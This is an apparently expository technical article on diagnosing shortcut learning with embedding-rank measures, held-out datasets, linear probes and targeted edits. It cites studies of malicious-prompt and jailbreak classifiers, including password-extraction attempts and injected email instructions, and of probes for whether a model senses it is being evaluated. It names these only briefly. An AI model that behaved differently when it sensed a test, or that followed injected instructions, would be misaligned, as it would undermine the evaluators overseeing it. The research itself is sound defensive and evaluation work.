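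Near-duplicates can lower the rank substantially when they are unevenly distributed. Suppose a varied set of images has equal variance in 50 directions. Replacing a tenth of the set with near-copies of one typical image lowers the participation ratio from 50 to about 36, and replacing half lowers it to about 8. The copies form a tight cluster away from the average, and the line between that cluster and the other images becomes the dominant direction. If the copied image is a mallard on a lake, an evaluator comparing the images at the two ends of this direction could easily think that the network had learned to rely on water.

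Repeating every image the same number of times leaves the covariance matrix unchanged but exaggerates the sample size. If a set of 2,000 images contains only 200 different images, each repeated ten times, the matrix still has at most 199 nonzero eigenvalues. If the true participation ratio is 50, the estimate from this set would be about 40, compared with about 49 from 2,000 different images.

Format alone can also change the effective dimension. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) embedded the same 637 tables in several formats with one text encoder. The effective dimension was 45.2 for CSV (plain text with commas between the cells), 56.0 for Markdown and 58.7 for HTML, which is 30% above the CSV value. In a two-dimensional plot, the collection as a whole was well spread out, but groups of closely related tables formed tight clusters. An evaluation set built from a few of these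 groups would have covered much less of the space.

A template that every example shares has little effect on the spectrum, because it shifts all the embeddings by a similar amount and centring removes the shift. If the examples use two templates, however, the difference between them can become the leading direction. That direction is unrelated to the label if both templates are equally common in each class.

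Evaluators can remove near-duplicates, recompute the rank within each topic or template, and check whether several independent encoders also give a low rank on the same examples.

### Training settings

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small language models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting the embedding weights. They varied the batch size (the number of training sequences processed per step), weight decay, learning rate and amount of training text. They mainly measured the effective rank of the *unembedding matrix*, the weights that turn the last embedding into a score for each token in the vocabulary. This matrix corresponds to the head of a classifier, so its rank describes weights, not embeddings.

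Larger batches and stronger weight decay raised the effective rank but didn't consistently improve performance. As batches grew, the loss fell and then rose. Among the 28-million-parameter models with nearly the same loss, the effective rank varied from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that in small batches, frequent tokens dominate the updates and push the rows of the matrix in similar directions.

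Across all the models, the rank of the unembedding matrix had a correlation of −0.70 with the loss, so models with a higher rank tended to be better. Controlling for the training settings weakened this correlation to −0.13. The effective rank of the last token's embeddings had a correlation of +0.77 with the loss, so models with a higher rank tended to be worse, but this correlation fell to −0.12 with the same controls. An evaluator who ignored the training settings could have concluded that a high rank was good or bad, depending on which matrix they measured.

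The rank of the embeddings was less sensitive to the settings than the rank of the unembedding matrix. It hardly changed with batch size, though it rose under strong weight decay, so the study gives only limited evidence that batch size would cause false alarms in a detector based on embeddings. The study does suggest that a low rank in the unembedding matrix is a poor sign of trouble.

The study also tests whether a low rank causes damage. Pythia-14M, a small language model from an earlier project, got worse late in training, as the rank of its unembedding matrix dropped sharply. A new model with nearly the same design and training showed neither change. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained that model on less text and with smaller batches, its rank became very low, but its loss did not get worse.

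The length of training can also change the rank. Kapil and Upla tracked a vision transformer over 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Its effective rank rose steadily for the token that summarises the whole image and stayed fairly stable for the embeddings of individual patches. Neural collapse would instead lower the rank over time, so an evaluator cannot tell from the number of epochs alone whether to correct the rank up or down.

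Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing geometric measures only between models with matched training settings, and using them alongside tests on actual tasks. For shortcut detection, training several copies of the comparison model with different random seeds would also help. A difference from the suspect model means little if the copies differ from one another by as much.

### When rank rises as a model gets worse

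A shortcut detector based on Park and colleagues' results would look for a low or falling rank, but Wang found a case in which the worst model had the highest rank.

He continued training Qwen3-0.6B for 1,000 steps, three times under each of several conditions. The healthy runs used a varied set of instructions and answers. In one damaged condition, the model saw the same eight examples repeatedly. Every measurement used the same 256 held-out texts (about 31,000 tokens), so a change in the evaluation data can't explain the results.

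The repeated training examples raised the held-out loss by 75%, from 2.53 to 4.43, and the effective rank of the covariance matrix rose from 174.8 to 329.2. The total variance grew, but the variance along the leading direction shrank. Its share fell from about 13% to 9%, leaving more of the variance in the many smaller directions. Wang reports this redistribution but doesn't claim to know what caused it. The duplicates were in the training data, and the evaluation set stayed varied. Duplicates in the evaluation set would tend to lower the rank.

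RankMe rose in every run with and without centring, so centring does not explain this rise. Centring matters for the runs with an excessive learning rate, where the centred and uncentred versions could move in opposite directions. The uncentred calculation treats the average embedding as one more direction. Wang scaled all the token vectors to the same length, so any decrease in the squared length of their average increases the variance around it by the same amount. The token vectors became less similar to one another in these runs, so their average became shorter.

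Centring the embeddings can reverse the trend in effective rank. Suppose the average has a squared length of 12 and the embeddings vary along two other directions with a variance of 2 each. After damage, the average has a squared length of 6 and the variances are 7 and 3. The centred effective rank falls from 2 to 1.84 because the two variances are now unequal. The uncentred effective rank rises from 2.09 to 2.84 because the average no longer dominates. This explanation fits the changes reported in Wang's paper, though the paper does not test it directly. An evaluator who wants to know how the embeddings differ from one another should centre them and track the length of the average separately.

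A rising rank does not necessarily mean damage, either. Both versions of RankMe rose slightly when Wang trained the model on mathematics problems. The model's loss on new problems of that kind fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while its loss on the original type of text rose from 2.58 to 2.98, so it had adapted to one task at the expense of the other.

Wang also tested an alarm that watched five measures for changes in either direction. It detected all three kinds of damage in every test, within 10 to 60 steps. But the held-out loss, which needs no human labels for a language model, gave a warning at least as early in eight of nine cases. In all three tests, the alarm also went off on a healthy run. Wang had set its thresholds using two healthy runs, and the third differed from them by more than the variation within a run. The results show that it is hard to set a threshold even with healthy runs of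 the same model for comparison, but they do not give a false-alarm rate for shortcut detection, because all the runs used the same small model and none of the damage came from a known shortcut.

### Equal ranks, different embeddings

Two sets of embeddings can have the same effective rank but different spectra. The earlier spectrum, with one large eigenvalue and 1,000 small ones, has an effective rank of 63, and a single direction holds half of the variance. A spectrum with 63 equal eigenvalues and no others also has an effective rank of 63, but each direction holds only about 1.6% of the variance.

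Also reporting the participation ratio would separate these two spectra, because it is 4 for the first and 63 for the second. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a study of features inside language models, uses a second rank measure to distinguish a spectrum with only a few directions from one with a single large component and a long tail.

Even the full spectrum does not determine how the points are arranged. Four tight clusters at the corners of a square, one for each combination of bird and background, can have the same two eigenvalues as a round cloud with no clusters. Kulkarni and colleagues note the same limitation for the unembedding matrix, where effective rank cannot distinguish different spatial arrangements of the rows that have the same singular values. Some of their models with a high rank still had many rows pointing in similar directions. A scatter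 plot of the leading projections would show the clusters in the bird example, and takes little extra computation once the evaluator has the eigenvectors.

### What a single rank value can support

If a two-class image classifier has an effective rank of 1.2, an evaluator who knows which formula produced the number can conclude that nearly all the variance lies along one direction, for the layer and images measured. This does not show that the model learned a shortcut, because a well-trained classifier without one could easily have such a value. An effective rank of 300 would not rule out a shortcut either, because noise or many irrelevant differences between the images could produce it.

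A rank value is more informative when compared with values from several models that have the same architecture, classes and training settings, measured on the same examples with the same formula. If the suspect model's value falls well outside their range, its embeddings are probably different in some way, but the cause could still be overfitting or an unnoticed change in training. Without this comparison, a single low value is a reason to examine the leading directions, but not enough evidence to claim that the model relies on a shortcut.

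## Confirming a suspected shortcut

To confirm that a model relies on a shortcut, an evaluator has to check its predictions on examples where the cue does not predict the label. The evaluator can take these examples from a dataset not used in training, construct them to break the correlation, or make them by changing only the cue in existing examples.

### Holding out whole datasets

Developers use classifiers to catch malicious prompts to language models, such as requests for harmful content or instructions an attacker has hidden in an email. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts from 18 datasets and trained linear classifiers on embeddings from the last layer of a frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B.

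In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other four. Every dataset then appears in both the training and the test data. In *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, the classifier trains on all the datasets except one and is tested on that one. Fomin measured the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. It was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from 0.4% to about 9%. Across four language models, the gap between the two AUCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The spectrum couldn't have revealed this gap, because both tests used the same frozen embeddings and differed only in the classifier head.

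Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognises a prompt's source can often predict its label from that alone. A second linear classifier correctly identified the source dataset for 89.1% of the prompts. But single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap. On five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt in reasonable proportions, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset being tested was left out of training.

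A lower score on a held-out dataset does not prove that the classifier used a shortcut. Accuracy on Mosscap, in which users try to trick a model into revealing a password, fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when Fomin held it out. The other datasets contain hardly any such attempts, so the classifier was also facing an unfamiliar attack. The test can also miss a shortcut if the held-out dataset resembles one still in the training data. Accuracy on two collections of harmful requests was 71.1% when Fomin held out one at a time, but 44.6% when the whole category was missing from training.

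To find out which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin used a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites each embedding as a sum of many features, only a few of them active at once. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. The *coefficient retention* is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

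A feature whose weight is 2 in the full classifier and 0.06 without one of the datasets has a retention of 0.03, even if removing any other dataset changes nothing. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention of at most 0.5, and Fomin classes these as shortcuts. The share depends on the threshold, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Some features classed as shortcuts may be legitimate. For example, a feature that responds to attempts to extract a password could lose most of its weight without Mosscap because it is less useful for classifying the remaining data. Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

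Fomin also measured how much the direction that separates malicious from harmless prompts overlaps with the directions that identify the dataset. The 16 directions that best predicted the dataset contained 9.2% of the norm of the classifier's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random subspaces of the same size. The random value matches 16/4,096, the share of the squared length expected by chance. Projecting these 16 directions out of the embeddings lowered held-out accuracy by 1.75 points on average, while removing random ones had almost no effect. The changes on individual datasets could be much larger, with accuracy rising 21.4 points on one and falling 34.4 on another.

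The overlap could arise even without a shortcut. Some datasets are entirely malicious and others entirely harmless, so a direction that perfectly captured malicious intent would also help to identify which dataset an example came from. Fomin treats the result as consistent with overlapping signals but not as proof that one causes the other.

### Separating format from content

Some researchers use linear probes to test for *evaluation awareness*, meaning that a language model represents whether it is being tested or talking to a real user. They typically train the probe to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. Benchmark questions tend to follow templates, such as a question with four lettered answers, so the probe could succeed by recognising the template.

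In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied format and context separately, using four sets of prompts. The first two were the usual questions from benchmarks, three in this case, and messages from real chats. For the third, a language model rewrote chat messages as benchmark questions without changing what the user wanted. The fourth contained opening turns from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, which look like ordinary conversation. The chat messages originally had a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the benchmark questions, so Devbunova selected 1,076 chat messages to match the questions in length.

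The table gives the share of each set that the probes classified as evaluation, using embeddings from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual dialogues | Chat messages | Chat rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat messages only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

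When format and context disagreed, the first probe classified by format. Its training data had a bias ratio of 100%, so no example could teach it to rely on context over format. When the chat messages were rewritten in an academic tone but without a template, the probe still classified almost none of them as evaluation, so it was responding to the template and not to formal language.

An error in the rewriting almost hid part of this effect. The language model sometimes answered the questions it wrote, and with those answers present, the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, it classified 94–95% as evaluation. An edit can thus change more than the feature it targets, which can make reliance on that feature look weaker or stronger than it is.

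The second probe's results are harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the paired design as recovering a genuine context signal. But Devbunova tested the probe on a random fifth of the same four sets, in which all the conversational evaluation prompts came from MuTual and one language model had written all the benchmark-style chat messages. The probe could have learned to recognise these two sources. It also failed to classify as evaluation any of the prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Llama may not represent those prompts as tests, but the result is no evidence that the probe had learned a general concept of being tested. Testing the probe on conversational evaluation prompts from a source other than MuTual would be a better check.

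### Changing only the suspected cue

An evaluator can also edit an example and compare the model's predictions before and after the edit. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to systems that tell genuine speech from synthetic speech. It distinguishes the traces that speech synthesis leaves in a recording from accidental effects of how a dataset's producers processed it. In ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset for this task, the amount of silence around the speech differs strongly between genuine and synthetic recordings, so a detector could learn to classify recordings by their silence.

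They added four seconds of silence to the start of the synthetic recordings and measured how the *detection cost*, a weighted combination of the two kinds of error, changed relative to its original value. The table compares two detectors. When training the second, Rubio and colleagues randomly trimmed silence from some recordings and made other alterations. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the reported figures.

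| Detector | Test data | Original cost | Relative increase | Absolute increase | Cost with silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trimming | 2019 | 0.004 | 63.7 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Trimming | 2019 | 0.203 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| No trimming | 2021 | 0.302 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Trimming | 2021 | 0.442 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.57 |

The first detector's relative increase is so large largely because its original cost was so low. Its cost rose about 130 times as much as the second detector's in relative terms, but only about two and a half times as much in absolute terms. Likewise, the relative effect on the first detector almost disappeared on the 2021 data, but the absolute effect fell by only about a third. The contrast between the detectors still seems real on the 2019 data, because when Rubio and colleagues added silence to the genuine recordings as well, the first detector's cost rose just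 as much and the second's fell slightly. On the 2021 data, adding silence to both kinds of recording lowered the cost for both detectors. Rubio and colleagues explain that the dataset's producers had removed silence from the genuine recordings, so adding it made them more like the training data again.

The paper also does not specify whether the software adds the silence before or after it cuts each recording to the input length of both detectors, about 4.04 seconds. If it adds the silence first and then keeps only the beginning of each recording, almost no speech is left. Silence at the end of a recording would not displace the speech, and it also raised the first detector's cost on the 2019 data by a factor of about 45, so that result is safer evidence that the detector relies on silence.

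Other edits damage legitimate features. Filtering out frequencies below 2 kHz in all the recordings made every detector perform much worse, including those trained with trimming. Rubio and colleagues conclude that the filter removed traces of synthesis that a good detector should use, since much of the information in speech lies below 2 kHz. A detector that relied on a low-frequency shortcut would also do worse after this edit, so the drop in performance doesn't show whether a detector used a shortcut. Adding silence is more informative because it leaves the speech intact, provided the detector still receives that speech.

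Comparing several detectors also helps confirm a shortcut. Telephone codecs, which compress speech for transmission, caused similar relative increases in cost whether or not training had included trimming (0.81 and 0.68 for the GSM codec). Rubio and colleagues attribute uniform effects like this to unfamiliar recording conditions and treat an effect concentrated in some detectors as a sign of a shortcut. This is a useful indication, but detectors trained on the same data could share a shortcut and all fail together.

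Editing text without changing its meaning is difficult. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) says that a changed decision can be interpreted as reliance on a shortcut only if the edit preserves the information relevant to safety. It also points out that some apparent cues are part of the task. For example, a marker for untrusted content indicates where a text came from, and a safety filter that ignored it might be worse.

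### Why a readable attribute may go unused

A successful linear probe is often the first evidence that a model encodes a suspected cue. But as the bird-only encoder illustrated, the probe may be detecting something correlated with the cue rather than the cue itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that later layers may never use the information a probe detects, and that a flexible enough probe can fit noise.

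Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how noise can mislead even a linear probe. Let $z$ be the position of an example along one eigenvector of the embeddings, $\sigma^2$ the variance along it and $f$ the attribute. A probe trained on $n$ examples with a ridge penalty $\lambda$ gives this direction the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}(z, f)}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

In a finite sample, the covariance between a direction and the attribute is rarely exactly zero, even if the two are unrelated. Without a penalty, the probe divides this chance covariance by the direction's variance, which inflates the weights of directions with little variance. With 8,000 examples and an attribute with a standard deviation of 1, an irrelevant direction typically gets a weight of about 0.01 if its standard deviation is 1, but about 1.1 if it is 0.01. A penalty of 10,000 reduces the second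 weight to about 0.0001.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. After training a probe, they replaced one person's position along its direction with another person's and checked whether the model's prediction of the birth decade changed accordingly. The unpenalised probe predicted the birth year more accurately, with a squared error of 0.067 against 0.251 for a penalised one. But swapping positions along its direction left the error in the decade at 13.7, the same as without a swap. With the penalised probe the error was 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction they had optimised directly for this test. The unpenalised probe's squared error is misleadingly low because they measured it on the training examples. With 4,096 weights and 8,000 examples, such a probe would explain about half the variance of even a random attribute.

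A penalty is therefore a sensible default, but it could make a probe miss a real shortcut with little variance and a large weight in the head. The researchers do not claim that a penalised probe will find the directions a model uses.

A probe's direction may also mix information that the model uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B after instructing the model to respond incorrectly to factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the embeddings into features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer when changed slightly. Removing features that ranked high on both alignment and effect flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high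 only on alignment flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

Removing the shared features flipped more answers partly because the researchers had chosen those features for their influence on the answer. The difference was smaller when they chose the features on one half of the data and removed them on the other, where removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Still, most answers did not change when the researchers removed features that the probe weighted heavily.

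Several controls make a probe's accuracy easier to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training, requires two. The first is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which shows how much it can fit without any real information. The second is to build the strongest possible classifier from surface differences such as wording. The second control matters in safety research because a list of the words in each text was enough to separate the labels in each of 14 public safety datasets in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026).

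An untrained network is a third control. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) used a probe to read the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes from an image network's embeddings (*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*). The probe explained about 90% of the variance in these positions when the network was trained and 66% when its weights were random. An evaluator who found 66% in a trained network might have credited training with information that an untrained network also provides.

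These controls show whether the probe's accuracy is meaningful, but establishing that the model uses the cue still requires an intervention or a test on data that separates the cue from the class. If nobody has suspected a cue yet, the model's mistakes can suggest one. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) collects examples that the model correctly assigns to a class and others that it wrongly assigns to the same class. It then searches for a few directions in the embeddings that are enough to produce that prediction for both groups. If the groups are waterbirds and landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, the shared directions might encode water. They might also encode webbed feet or a long bill, if the misclassified landbirds happen to look like ducks, so the result is a candidate shortcut that still needs testing.

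### An evaluator's procedure

The tests are easiest to combine when the first ones rule out the simplest explanations. Suppose a classifier of malicious prompts correctly classifies 94% of an evaluation set, and someone notices that most of the malicious prompts are over 200 words long.

| Group | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Long, malicious | 900 | 882 (98%) |
| Short, malicious | 100 | 60 (60%) |
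| Short, harmless | 900 | 873 (97%) |
| Long, harmless | 100 | 69 (69%) |

Prompt length is easy to measure, so the evaluator has these group accuracies from the start. They are grounds for suspecting a shortcut but not proof of one, because short malicious prompts may be harder to judge for lack of context, and long harmless ones may discuss more sensitive subjects. To give the example a spectrum, suppose the embedding has one component for malicious intent and one for length, each with a variance of 1, and 20 other directions, each with a variance of 0.1.

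1. *Fix the conventions.* The evaluator takes one vector per prompt from the last layer before the head, centres the embeddings and computes the participation ratio from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The result is 4.6. Using the same choices throughout rules out a difference in layer or formula as the reason for any later contrast. The number alone says nothing about length.

2. *Compare with matched references.* On another set of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless prompts, in which length is unrelated to the label, the same classifier has a participation ratio of 7.3. The sample size and the number of classes are the same, so neither explains the lower value. Copies of the classifier trained with other random seeds give between 4.4 and 4.8 on the suspect set, which rules out an unlucky training run. These copies learned from the same data, however, and would share any shortcut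 in it. An untrained copy is not a good standard for a normal rank. On three image benchmarks, Kutluozen and colleagues found participation ratios of at most 3.8 in untrained networks and between 8.7 and 16.6 in trained ones.

3. *Balance the sample.* The evaluator draws 100 prompts from each group and, for comparison, 400 at the original bias ratio. The participation ratio is about 7.3 on the balanced sample and 4.6 on the other. The mix of prompts had therefore lowered the rank, and the evaluator can rule out that the encoder has largely lost either component. The classifier is not cleared, because its head may still give length a large weight. If every malicious prompt were long and every harmless one short, no balanced sample would exist, and the evaluator would have to create the missing groups by editing.

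4. *Inspect the directions.* Among the malicious prompts alone, the direction with the most variance separates long prompts from short ones. The correlation disappears when the evaluator shuffles the lengths, so the embeddings do encode length or something that goes with it. Reading the prompts suggests an alternative: the long ones mostly contain role-play, a common and legitimate sign of a jailbreak. But the same direction also separates long harmless prompts, which contain pasted documents and no role-play. This rules out role-play as the whole explanation of the direction, though not that the classifier ignores it.

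5. *Change the cue.* The evaluator adds 200 words of neutral background to 500 of the short harmless prompts, and reviewers who don't know the predictions confirm that the prompts are still harmless. The classifier had flagged 15 of them as malicious and now flags 155. As a control, the evaluator rewords the same 500 prompts without changing their length, and the classifier flags 20. Editing as such can't explain the increase. A different kind of added text gives 149, which makes it unlikely that the particular wording is responsible. Shortening the long malicious prompts would be a less useful test, because it might remove the role-play along with the words, much as the low-frequency filter removed traces of speech synthesis.

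6. *Report reliance as a change in predictions.* Of the 500 predictions, 142 changed from harmless to malicious and 2 changed the other way. The evaluator reports that the added length changed 28.8% of the predictions, with a standard error of two percentage points, against 2.6% for the control edit. The padded prompts were flagged as often as the naturally long harmless ones, at 31%, so length could account for the whole difference between those two groups. The report should also name the prompts and the amount of text, because the figure may not hold for malicious prompts or for 20 added words. If the prompts come from several sources, holding out each source in turn would show how much accuracy the classifier loses on new data.

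If the added text had changed no more predictions than the control edit, the evaluator could have ruled out strong reliance on length in short harmless prompts, even though the embeddings encode length and the participation ratio was low. The 60% accuracy on short malicious prompts would then need another explanation.
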